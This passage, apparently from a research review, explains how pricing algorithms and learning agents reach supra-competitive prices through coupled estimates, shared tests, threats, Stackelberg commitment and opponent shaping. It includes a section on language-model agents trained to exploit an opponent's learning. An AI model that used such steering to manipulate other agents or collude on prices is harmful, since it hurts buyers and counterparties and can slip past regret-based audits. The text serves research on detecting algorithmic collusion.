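| 4 | Low | Low | 2.70, 2.71 | 2.70, 2.75 |
| 5 | Low | Low | 2.70, 2.54 | 2.70, 2.57 |
| 6 | High | High | 2.73, 2.54 | 2.73, 2.57 |

A's test pays 5, which makes the low price look better to A. The same round pays B nothing, so B's estimate for the high price drops and B switches too. Once both charge the low price, their estimates for it fall quickly. Their estimates for the high price barely change because they seldom charge it, so those estimates still reflect the period when both did. By round 6 both sellers are back at the high price, and they stay there until a few more random tests raise an estimate for the low price again. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The sellers cooperate most of the time,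 with occasional spells of competition.

A brief price war after a price cut is, on its own, poor evidence of a reward-punishment scheme. In these six rounds, one seller cuts its price, the other responds with a cut, a short price war follows, and both return to the high price. The sequence looks much like a punishment, but neither program stores the previous round's prices or gives any weight to the future.

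Coupling occurs only when exploration is rare. Banchio and Mantegazza derived a threshold for the share of random choices above which coupling disappears, and according to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), this threshold depends on the game's payoffs. Coupling also disappears if the program updates every estimate at the same speed. To do that, the program must calculate what the prices it did not charge would have earned, which requires information about demand or feedback from the platform. Asker and his co-authors gave some of their programs such information and got lower prices. Calvano and colleagues point out that the programs then depend on the information their designers supply about the market, and in this case the designers had built in the assumption that rivals would behave competitively.

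Coupling can also lead agents to divide a market. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model of auctions for search keywords, the bidding programs learn to divide the keywords among themselves, a pattern familiar from human cartels. Banchio and Mantegazza also prove that coupling can sustain high prices in the setting that Asker and his co-authors studied, so over-optimistic starting values and uneven updating may both keep prices high in the same market.

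It is less clear how long such prices would last. Banchio and Mantegazza's mathematical analysis covers programs with a learning rate close to zero. Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed and prove that, in their family of games, programs without memory end up at the competitive price if exploration is rare but never stops. However, this can take an extremely long time, which grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises.

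The delay comes from the discounted future value that Q-learning adds to each profit. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a best estimate of 4.00, the program moves the estimate for a price that earned nothing towards 3.80. Competition slowly lowers these inflated estimates, but random trials of bad low prices keep raising them again. A seller that later adopts one of these prices earns less than estimated and returns to a higher price. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one of the sellers from exploring unprofitable prices, the programs reached the competitive price in a reasonable time. An observer with a year of data may be unable to tell a price that would eventually fall from one that never would.

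### Price tests that coincide

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied UCB programs tuned for pricing. A UCB program schedules its tests based on its own records. Two sellers that serve the same customers will have similar records, so their tests will tend to fall in the same periods. Banchio and Mantegazza distinguish this from their own mechanism, in which the sellers test at unrelated times and only their estimates become linked.

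The logit market shows how much overlap is enough. A cut from 1.80 to 1.61 raises a seller's profit from 0.327 to 0.364 if the rival stays at 1.80, but the seller earns only 0.276 if the rival is testing 1.61 too. If a share c of the tests coincide, the average result of a test is

0.276c + 0.364(1 − c),

which is below 0.327 once c exceeds about 0.42. So the profitable cut looks unprofitable even if the seller is alone in more than half of its tests. If each seller tested at random in 5% of periods, only about 5% of its tests would coincide with the rival's, and the gain would be easy to see.

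The sellers must get similar results, though they need not be exact copies. According to Douglas and colleagues, Hansen and his co-authors found that the effect was sensitive to random variation in profits, which makes the two sellers' records differ, so their tests gradually stop matching. Douglas and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in a logit market with a competitive price of 3 and a maximum price of 10. Their UCB programs learned to charge 10 when profits contained no noise, and generally charged much less when profits were noisy. Real sales figures are noisy, which makes this mechanism less likely in markets with few customers. It may matter more among agents that receive identical inputs, such as copies of one language model.

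### What is provable about local learners

All four mechanisms depend on details of a program, which leaves open whether any general property of a learner guarantees a competitive result. Vanishing external regret does not, because it is compatible with arbitrarily high prices in the market without an outside option that Nisan and Zerah studied. Suppose that production costs nothing, the competitive price is 2, and both sellers charge 3 in seven rounds out of eight and 21 in the eighth. They split the market every round, so each earns 1.50 when the price is 3 and 10.50 when it is 21, or 2.63 on average.

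Suppose one seller switches to a single fixed price. The best response to a rival charging 3 is about 2.56, but charging that in every round earns only 1.68 on average, because the seller no longer profits much from the rare rounds. The best response to a rival charging 21 is about 18.2, which earns 2.14 on average because the seller sells almost nothing in ordinary rounds. No fixed price earns as much as 2.63, so neither seller has any external regret.

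Swap regret exposes the problem. It measures how much more an agent would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it used it, with a better one. Over n rounds, with aₜ the action in round t and uₜ its payoff as before,

swap regret = (1/n) × max over φ of Σ [ uₜ(φ(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ) ],

where φ is a rule that names a replacement for each action. A seller that charged 2.56 wherever it had charged 3, and 18.2 wherever it had charged 21, would earn about 0.88 more per round. That is a third of its income, so a learner that drives its swap regret to zero cannot keep up this arrangement.

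Nisan and Zerah show that an even weaker requirement is enough. They call one action empirically dominated by another if the other would have done better in all but a tiny share of past rounds, given what the other agents did in each round. A learner is domination-avoiding if, in the long run, it almost never takes dominated actions, whatever the other agents do. More exactly, for any share ε above zero, there must be a tolerance d above zero such that, in the long run, at most a share ε of the learner's actions are ones that some alternative would have beaten in at least a share 1 − d of past rounds.

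In the example, the price of 21 fails that test. A price of 18 would have earned 17.1 instead of 10.5 in the rare rounds and slightly more in the ordinary ones, so it would have done better in every round. A seller that avoids dominated prices would therefore stop charging 21.

Many standard methods belong to this class:

- Mean-based learners, which almost never take an action whose average past payoff is clearly below that of another. They include the Multiplicative Weights method with a constant learning rate, which raises an action's probability according to what it would have earned, as well as Follow the Perturbed Leader and EXP3.
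- Fictitious play, in which an agent plays a best response to the overall mix of actions that the others have used so far.
- Multiplicative Weights with a learning rate that shrinks over time. This common version is no longer mean-based.
- Every method that guarantees vanishing swap regret. No such method is mean-based.
- Versions of these with memory, which run a separate copy of the learner for each of a finite number of situations, such as each combination of last period's prices.

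The proof that these learners compete works by eliminating prices, starting with the highest. For example, in the standard logit market, both sellers might choose from prices between 1.20 and 1.90 in steps of 0.10. If cutting its price from the highest remaining one raises a seller's profit when the rival also charges that price, the same cut raises its profit when the rival charges any lower price, so each step requires checking only one case.

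| Highest remaining price | Profit from staying, with the rival at the same price | Profit from a cut of 0.10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 0.337 | 0.377 | Both drop 1.90 |
| 1.80 | 0.327 | 0.355 | Both drop 1.80 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.320 | Both drop 1.70 |
| 1.60 | 0.272 | 0.277 | Both drop 1.60 |
| 1.50 | 0.234 | 0.227 | 1.50 survives |

Once both sellers have almost stopped charging 1.90, a price of 1.80 earns less than 1.70 in nearly every round, so it becomes empirically dominated too. Prices of 1.20 and 1.30 are eliminated in the same way, because a seller charging either would earn more by charging a little more. Only 1.40 and 1.50 are left, on either side of the competitive price of 1.473. Nisan and Zerah prove that two domination-avoiding sellers in a symmetric logit market end up within two price steps of the competitive price in almost all rounds. The theorem describes the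 long run without estimating how long elimination takes, and it applies only when both sellers are domination-avoiding.

Nisan and Zerah's result does not cover Q-learning, because Q-learning takes future profit into account. Memory alone would not exclude it, since agents with memory can still be domination-avoiding. A domination-avoiding seller would stop charging 1.80 because 1.67 would have earned more in each past round, whereas a Q-learning seller may keep charging 1.80 if cutting its price has led to states with low profits. Nisan and Zerah regard the exclusion of such agents as the main limitation of their result, because any agent clever enough to give up a gain now for a larger one later can also collude.

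Their explanation covers only far-sighted programs. The sellers in the coupling example ignored the future, yet they mostly charged a dominated price, as did the identical UCB programs. Neither pair can have been domination-avoiding, because they could not tell from their own payoffs how the alternative would have done in the same rounds. A price that stays high for long enough in this market therefore indicates that at least one seller's program is not domination-avoiding.

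By the theorem, domination-avoiding agents reach whatever result survives elimination, which is good for buyers in a pricing game but can be bad in other settings. Suppose two coding agents share a test suite, and each chooses between maintaining it and leaving the work to the other, with the same payoffs as in the two-price game. Two domination-avoiding agents would both neglect the suite and get a payoff of 1 each instead of 3, though neither has made a mistake or tried to influence the other. Nisan and Zerah mention network routing and resource sharing as settings where designers would want agents to cooperate.

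### Conditions and visible signs

The last row of the table covers this case of competent agents in a game with a bad equilibrium.

| Mechanism | Required conditions | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical programs act alike | Same deterministic rule and matching records, with no independent noise | The sellers change prices in the same rounds, including during tests, and almost never undercut alone |
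| Starting values are too high | Estimates begin above any real payoff, with little or no random exploration | Prices freeze, profitable cuts have old and low estimates, and new starting values lead to a different final price |
| Estimates adjust at different speeds | The program updates one estimate at a time and explores rarely | Long spells at the high price alternate with short joint price wars, even among programs without memory |
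| Price tests coincide | Similar programs time their tests by similar records, with little noise in profits | Tests cluster in the same periods, and low prices look profitable only in the tests that a seller ran alone |
| Competent agents reach a bad equilibrium | Each agent does better by its own measure if it does not cooperate | Every agent is close to a best response, and no agent could gain by changing its own action |

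## How agents anticipate and influence one another

Two competent local optimisers in the two-price game undercut each other and earn 1 each, and neither can earn more by changing its own price for one round. A strategic agent may earn more, because its price today can change what the other seller does later. It can threaten to retaliate, commit to an action that the other will adapt to, or steer how the other learns. Each method sacrifices some immediate payoff, so a strategic agent can look incompetent to an observer who treats the other agents' behaviour as fixed.

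### Threats and patience

The threat of permanent low prices deters a cut if a seller's discount factor δ is high enough. The earlier calculation for the two-price game extends to any prisoner's dilemma. Let T be the payoff from undercutting alone, R the payoff from joint restraint and P the payoff from joint undercutting. Never cutting is at least as good as cutting when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

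With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. The payoff of 0 for holding out alone does not affect this value, because both sellers charge the low price once the punishment starts. The threat is also credible, because charging the low price is a best response for a seller who expects the other to charge it from then on.

Milder punishments need more patience. These thresholds are for the same payoffs.

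| Response to a cut | Smallest discount factor that deters the cut |
|---|---|
| Both charge the low price for ever | 0.50 |
| Both charge it for three rounds, then return to the high price | 0.54 |
| Both charge it for two rounds, then return | 0.62 |
| Tit-for-tat, in which a seller copies the other's last price | 0.67 |
| Both charge it for one round, then return | None below 1 |

Cutting its price gains the seller 2, and each round of joint low prices costs it 2, so a single such round in the future never quite outweighs the gain. Under tit-for-tat, the punishment also lasts one round, but the seller that cut its price has to charge the high price during that round to bring back joint high prices, so it earns 0 and loses 3.

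Slow detection weakens the threat of punishment. If a seller can undercut for m rounds before the other notices, permanent punishment deters undercutting only when δ^m is at least 0.5, where δ is the discount factor. That requires a δ of at least about 0.87 if detection takes five rounds and 0.94 if it takes twelve. A known final round removes the threat entirely in this game. Nobody can punish a cut in the last round, so both sellers undercut then. Nothing they do in the second-last round can change that, so they undercut there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

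Threats can support arrangements other than joint restraint. In game theory, results called folk theorems describe everything that patient players could sustain. In the version for pricing that *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* summarises, any pair of prices that gives each seller at least its competitive profit can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. For example, the sellers could take turns undercutting each other, so that each alternates between earning 5 and 0. If refusal ends the arrangement, the seller whose turn it is to earn 0 expects 5δ/(1 − δ²) from complying and 1/(1 − δ) from refusing, so it complies when δ is at least 0.25. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.3 are therefore too impatient to keep both prices high but patient enough to take turns.

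The folk theorem does not predict which arrangement the sellers will reach. Charging the low price in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) describe this as a basic problem for multi-agent learning, because agents can converge to an equilibrium that is bad for all of them.

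The theorem also does not cover how learning programs would reach an arrangement, or how much payoff they would give up while searching. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) trained pairs of Q-learning programs on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.95. The programs learned to cooperate, but slowly. Programs that stopped exploring early did not always settle on one equilibrium, yet over a million rounds they earned about 17% more in total than programs that explored for longer and reached the best outcome.

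The patience condition is therefore more useful for ruling out threats than for showing that they exist. Even if the programs are patient and see each other's prices, an analyst has to check how they respond to a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did.

### Committing to an action that the other adapts to

An agent can also influence a learner without punishing it. In the game below, the row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

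| | Column player goes left | Column player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player goes up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row player goes down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up earns the row player 1 more than down in either column, so down is dominated. The column player's best response to up is left, so the only Nash equilibrium is up and left, where both earn 1.

Suppose the column player is a local optimiser that adds up what left and right would each have earned so far and plays the one with the higher total. After the row player has played up for 100 rounds, left has a total of 100 and right has 0. The row player then switches to down. For about 100 rounds, the column player keeps playing left and the row player earns nothing. Right's total then overtakes left's, the column player switches to right, and the row player earns 2 a round instead of 1. The row player recovers its losses after another 100 rounds and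 is ahead from then on.

Throughout this period, the row player's external regret is 1 per round, because up would always have earned 1 more against the column player's actual moves. But those moves depended on the row player's, and if the row player had kept playing up, it would have kept earning 1.

A faulty program that always outputs "down" would produce the same record, including the payoff of 2 and the regret of 1. High regret can therefore indicate either influence or incompetence. If an experimenter made the column player always play "right", a row player that had chosen "down" to influence the column player, and could still learn, would switch to "up" and earn 3.

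The row player can do better still by randomising, playing down slightly more than half the time. Right remains the column player's best response, so the row player averages just under 2.5 and its regret falls to just over 0.5. This more skilful strategy has lower regret, so the size of an agent's regret does not measure how much influence it is exerting.

This limit of 2.5 is the row player's Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. It is the most that a leader can earn by committing to a rule, which may be random, and letting the other player choose a best response. (If two responses are equally good for the follower, the definition assumes it picks the one the leader prefers.)

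### How far a leader can push a learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a leader can average at least its Stackelberg value, minus an arbitrarily small margin, against any learner whose external regret vanishes. The leader mixes its actions so that the response it wants is the learner's unique best response. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a learner with vanishing regret can choose one in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

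They also proved that the leader can't average more than this value if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner's swap regret vanishes. The row player above therefore can't average more than 2.5 against a column player with vanishing regret, however it varies its play.

With three actions, some learners can lose more. This is a version of the game that Deng and his co-authors used. The leader's payoff comes first, and 0.1 replaces a small number in their proof.

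| | Learner goes left | Learner goes middle | Learner goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg value is 0. If the leader plays bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, and the leader loses 2. If the leader plays bottom half the time or less, no response gives it an average payoff above 0. But suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

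1. The leader plays top for 500 rounds. Left's total rises to 50, middle's falls to −500 and right's stays at 0. The learner goes left, and the leader earns nothing.
2. The leader switches to bottom. Left's total drops by 1 a round and is back to 0 after 50 rounds.
3. For the last 450 rounds, right has the highest total and the leader earns 2 a round. Middle would now pay the learner 1 a round, but its total does not climb back to 0 until the game ends.

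The leader averages 0.9 a round. The learner earns 0 in total, and no single action repeated every round would have earned more, so it has no external regret. But if it had gone to the middle each time it went right, it would have earned 450 more, which is a swap regret of 0.45 per round. Another agent may therefore be leading a learner that has low external regret but high swap regret.

The manipulation works against any mean-based learner, a class that includes several standard methods. Deng and colleagues described the leader's best plan as a steering problem, in which the learner's position is its running totals and the leader's actions change that position. They left open how to compute the solution in general. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) addresses the problem's computational difficulty, and *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) examines the effect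 of noise.

A leader needs to know a lot about the learner. In the first game, the row player has to know the column player's payoffs to see that it must go down more than half the time, and in the second, the leader also has to know the learner's rule for choosing actions. A leader that lacks this information has to experiment. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a learner that counters such experiments by setting a limit on the regret it will accept, called a regret budget. Both sides would then be acting strategically, and neither would have zero regret.

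### High prices without punishment

The same kind of leadership can keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* studies two sellers with no production costs who choose prices from a fine grid up to 1. A single buyer always buys from the cheaper seller. The competitive price is close to 0 and the monopoly price is 1. The first seller uses a learning program with vanishing regret. The second draws its price each round from a fixed distribution, whatever the first seller does, so it cannot reward or punish anyone.

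Suppose the second seller picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the first seller charges p, it is cheaper with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Its program therefore settles near 0.5 and earns 0.25. The second seller is cheaper in half the rounds, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, compared with almost nothing under competition.

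The second seller can improve on this by choosing its price at random. For every p between c and 1, it prices above p with probability c/p, and it charges the top price of 1 in a share c of rounds. The first seller then earns about c whichever price in that range it charges, and a slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 its best response. The second seller undercuts that price whenever it isn't charging the top price, and earns c × ln(1/c). This is largest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37, and both sellers then earn about 0.37. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, nearly three quarters of the monopoly price. The paper's numerical results, for grids of up to 200 prices, agree with this calculation.

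The paper proves that prices are high against a no-regret learner whenever the second seller uses a strategy that earns it at least as much as uniformly random prices, even if it hasn't found the best distribution. The learner gains too. If the second seller earns u per round on average, it must charge at least u/2 in at least a fraction u/2 of rounds. The first seller could therefore have earned at least u²/8 by always charging u/2, and a learner with vanishing regret does about as well. These guaranteed amounts are small, and the figure of 0.74 comes from calculating the best distribution.

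This outcome is hard to fit to the usual definition of collusion. Calvano and colleagues attribute a high price either to a reward-punishment scheme (genuine collusion) or to a failure to optimise (spurious collusion). Here neither seller punishes a price cut, so the outcome is not genuine collusion. It is not spurious collusion either, because if the first seller's swap regret vanishes and the second uses its best fixed distribution, neither can gain more than a negligible average amount by switching to any other program, including one that makes threats.

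A regret audit would nevertheless flag the second seller. The audit's calculation keeps the first seller's price fixed just below 1, in which case the second could earn almost 1 by always undercutting it slightly, so the second seller's external regret is about 0.63. But the first seller's program would learn to undercut in return. Whether the second seller is strategic depends on why it prices as it does, as with the seller that holds its price at 1.65 in the logit market.

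The result depends on one seller adapting while the other stays committed. If both use mean-based programs with vanishing regret, or both have vanishing swap regret, prices become competitive, as in Nisan and Zerah's theorem. The guarantee for mean-based programs is very weak in practice because the number of rounds in the paper's proof contains the factor k^(3k) for a grid of k prices. With 20 prices, that factor is about 10^78, although real programs may converge much sooner.

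The market is also unusually favourable to high prices, because the buyer always buys. In the logit market, where buyers can choose not to buy, the seller pricing at 1.65 and its rival at 1.55 reach a profit-gain index of only about 0.40. The first seller's regret is about 0.019 per period, because it would earn more by pricing at 1.51 if its rival stayed at 1.55.

Grondin and her co-authors discuss a related idea, which they credit to Rocher and colleagues, called adversarial collusion, in which one seller exploits regularities in its competitors' pricing programs in a way that raises every seller's profits. The competitors need not agree to anything and have little reason to object. Grondin and her co-authors argue that this is a more realistic danger than two identical programs that happen to settle on a high price. When they gave the programs different settings, they found it hard to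 reach an outcome where all sellers earned more than under competition. They report that a program that also learns to model its rivals makes such outcomes more robust.

### Steering the other agent's learning

A leader with a fixed strategy waits for the other agent to adapt. An agent that uses opponent shaping goes further and accounts for the other agent's learning process when it calculates what to do next. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first widely used method, LOLA.

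Describe each agent's behaviour by a list of adjustable numbers, θ₁ for agent 1 and θ₂ for agent 2, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total payoffs. An ordinary gradient learner asks how V₁ would change if it adjusted θ₁ slightly while θ₂ stayed the same, and takes a small step in the direction of improvement:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₁ means the rate of change with respect to θ₁, and α is the size of the step. This agent is a local optimiser. A LOLA agent assumes that agent 2 is about to take an ordinary step of its own, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, where η is agent 2's learning rate. It then improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after that step. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the update gains a second term:

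θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁ + αη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's behaviour, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's behaviour alters the direction in which agent 2 learns.

The up-and-down game shows what this term does. Let x be the probability that the row player goes up and y the probability that the column player goes right. Then V₁ = x + 2y and V₂ = x + y − 2xy. An ordinary gradient learner in the row position finds that V₁ rises by 1 for each unit of x, so it always moves towards up. The column player's step is η(1 − 2x), which moves it to the right when x is below one half. After that step, the row player's payoff is

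x + 2y + 2η(1 − 2x),

which changes by 1 − 4η for each unit of x. (This holds as long as y has not reached 0 or 1.) If η is 0.5, the rate is −1, so a LOLA agent moves towards down and draws the column player to the right.

Prediction alone would not produce this. An agent that forecast the column player's next step but treated it as fixed would still find that each unit of x adds 1, and would increase x. Foerster and his co-authors point out that LOLA, unlike earlier methods, calculates how its own behaviour changes the other agent's step.

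The LOLA experiments used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent receives −1 for joint cooperation and −2 for joint defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary gradient learners mostly ended in joint defection, with an average payoff of about −2. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. Neither agent was instructed to retaliate, so shaping another agent's learning can produce the kind of threat that the folk theorem describes. LOLA also had the highest average payoff in a tournament against several other learning methods.

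In the exact form of LOLA, an agent needs the other agent's parameters and the derivatives of both payoff functions. Foerster and colleagues also built a version that estimates the derivatives from samples of play, and another that infers the other agent's parameters from its behaviour. All three versions assume that the other agent takes ordinary gradient steps.

That assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. LOLA agents can also move away from stable points where ordinary learners would stay. COLA tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent, and another variant, SOS, blends LOLA with a more stable method, according to the history in *LOQA* (2024). *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) changes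 how the agent computes its update.

LOLA also accounts for only one learning step by the other player. In the up-and-down game with η at 0.1, the rate is 0.6 and a LOLA agent goes up, because the gain from one small step by the column player is less than the payoff lost by going down. Over several hundred rounds, the total gain would exceed the loss.

### Learning to shape from experience

Later methods need no formula for the other agent's learning and are not limited to one step. They treat a long stretch of play, during which the other agent updates many times, as a single task. An ordinary learner updates after each episode to raise its payoff within an episode, while the shaper updates only after a series of episodes, to raise its total payoff across them. If going down in early episodes leads the column player to go right in later ones, the shaper's total payoff includes that effect,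 so it can learn to go down without a model of why this works.

Meulemans and his co-authors worked out how to assign credit correctly in this setting. Learners usually average their experience over a batch of B games played in parallel. An action in one game therefore has only a small effect on the learner's next update, but that update changes the learner's behaviour in all B games. Their method gives an action in one game the credit

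(1/B) × [payoff still to come in this episode of that game + payoff in all later episodes of all B games].

Meulemans and colleagues showed that M-FOS, an earlier shaping method, gives too much weight to the current episode, which can obscure the benefit of influencing the learner. Another method, Shaper, searches for good policies by trial and selection, without using gradients. Meulemans and colleagues report that their own method learns faster and more stably, and that it led to cooperation in several social dilemmas, including one that required agents to coordinate over many steps.

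The shaper does not need to know the other agents' parameters or learning rules, but it must observe them through many updates, and their learning rules must stay the same. It then faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the other learners are part of the environment. A designer can therefore train a strategic agent, like a local optimiser, by instructing it to maximise its own payoff, provided the payoff covers a period long enough for the other agents to learn. An analyst who reads "maximise profit" in a program's specification still has to find out over what period, and whether other agents update within it.

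### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended this approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each chose its action by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". They played five games in parallel, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner saw the rules and the last round's result, and updated after each episode. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes that carried over between episodes, and updated only after all five episodes.

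The researchers used five games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In chicken, a player who goes straight while the other swerves gets 3, and the other gets 1. Both get 2 if they both swerve, and both lose 5 if they collide. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, but one who does so alone gets 0. A player who hunts hare gets 3 or 1, depending on what the other hunts. The fifth game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper, but not its opponent, gets 6 for joint cooperation. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

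| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Shaping helped both players in the last two games and only the shaper in the first three. Meulemans and his co-authors note that adding a learning-aware agent to a group of ordinary learners often improves results for everyone. Judging by the table, whether everyone benefits depends on the shaper's payoffs. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, cut back to a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating almost entirely.

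The shaper had more information than its opponent, which might have explained its success. To test this, Garcia Segura and her co-authors gave an ordinary learner a count of outcomes within each episode. The learner gained no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken it earned 2.60 against its opponent's 1.38, but this advantage came from the starting conditions rather than from shaping. When the researchers changed the words the opponent used for the two actions, which also changed its initial tendency to swerve, the same learner earned 1.00 against 3.00.

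The shapers also succeeded against opponents that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each opponent and adjusted some of its training settings, which makes this weaker evidence of robustness. They list as limitations that they used one small model and games with two actions, and that the agents could not talk to each other.

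In the up-and-down game, the agent exerting the influence has high regret and the learner has almost none. The prisoner's dilemma result reverses this pattern. With these payoffs, defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating, so an agent's external regret equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates. For the shaper to average 3.96, its opponent must have cooperated in almost 99% of rounds, which puts the opponent's regret at about 0.99. The shaper's own regret is close to 0. A learner with a no-regret guarantee would have stopped cooperating, so the shaper's success depended on its opponent lacking one. An analyst who finds that one agent has high regret and the other has low regret therefore cannot tell from those figures which of them, if either, is influencing the other.

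## Testing learning algorithms for strategic behaviour

An analyst who has the sellers' programs, and not only a record of play, can change one condition at a time and rerun the market. One such change is to make retaliation impossible or pointless. If a seller was keeping its price high because its rival would retaliate against a cut, the price should then fall. If the seller had merely failed to find a profitable cut, the change should make little difference.

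### The 2020 experiment

Most of these tests build on an experiment that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Two Q-learning programs, which explored less over time, sold in the logit market. Each could choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and had a memory of one period and a discount factor of 0.95. The researchers combined 100 learning rates with 100 exploration rates and ran each combination 1,000 times. A run ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods. Runs usually lasted between 400,000 and several million periods.

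Average profit-gain indices ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the combinations. At the setting examined most closely (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004), the average was 0.85, but the runs ended in several ways. In this table, "equilibrium" means that each program was playing a best response to the other's final pricing rule at the prices they reached.

| Final prices | Share of runs | Profit-gain index | Runs in equilibrium |
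|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and equal | 28% | 0.87 | 69% |
| Constant but different | 37% | 0.86 | 66% |
| Alternating between two pairs of prices | 24% | 0.85 | 29% |
| A longer cycle | 12% | 0.79 | 3% |

The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It was still 0.70 with 100 permitted prices, and also with large random swings in demand. A competitor that entered and left at random was the most disruptive change. It brought the index below 0.60 and made price cuts profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

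### Remove the memory

The simplest test is to train the programs again without any record of past prices. Each program then keeps one estimate per price and cannot detect whether its rival has just cut its price. A high price that depended on retaliation should fall to about 1.473, while one that depended on a gap in the seller's records can stay high.

Without memory, the programs in the 2020 experiment reached an index only slightly above 0.12. The price list alone can produce 0.12, because the next permitted price above 1.473 is 1.51. Calvano and colleagues concluded that their programs price competitively when nothing else is an equilibrium, and that the high prices of programs with memory must therefore come from more sophisticated strategies. But prices may also have fallen because removing memory shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15. Each entry then gets far more trials, so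 a program may find a price cut it would have overlooked with the larger table.

An analyst can also remove too little information from a program. Harrington suggested that, in this simple market, the law could prohibit programs that base their prices on a rival's past prices. To test this, Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, let each program remember only its own last price. Over 100 runs, profits were still closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When he forced one program to cut its price, the rival did not respond because it had no information about the cut. The first program then lowered its price further and earned less for a few periods before returning to the high price.

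Courthoud calls this self-punishment. The program assigns a low value to the cut because of what it would itself do in the next period. It would have to explore twice in a row to learn that holding the lower price is profitable, and it almost never does so once exploration is rare. Courthoud notes that the behaviour fits Harrington's definition of collusion, since the strategy punishes departures from the high price. But the rival never reacts, so its reaction cannot be keeping the price up. By the behavioural criterion, these sellers are local optimisers that have failed to find a more profitable strategy.

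### Set the discount factor near zero

The second test keeps the memory but lowers the discount factor, so that future rewards, and therefore punishment, have little or no effect on the programs' choices. In the 2020 experiment, the index fell smoothly with the discount factor, from over 0.80 to 0.16 when the discount factor reached 0.35. That is close to the 0.12 that the price list alone can produce.

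When the discount factor fell below 0.35, however, the index rose again slightly. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because the discount factor also affects the speed of learning. In a steady state, new profits have a weight of α(1 − δ) in the estimates. With α at 0.15, the weight is 0.0075 when δ is 0.95 and 0.15 when δ is zero, so earlier trials lose their influence much faster when δ is zero. A small rise at very low discount factors is therefore no evidence of a new strategy. Lowering α along with δ would keep the weight constant and make the comparison cleaner.

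Learning programs may also punish where theory says they should not. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, simulated airlines that sell a fixed number of seats before departure. Because the end date is known, reasoning backward from the last period rules out collusion in theory. But two standard neural-network learning methods learned, over many repeated sales seasons, to keep fares high and punish undercutting. So even if prices stay high where punishment would be irrational, the analyst still has to check whether the programs punish.

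### Change how the programs explore

More random exploration makes a seller more likely to find a price cut it has overlooked, and it breaks the link between two sellers' estimates. A spurious high price should therefore fall, but one sustained by retaliation should survive, provided the exploration eventually fades.

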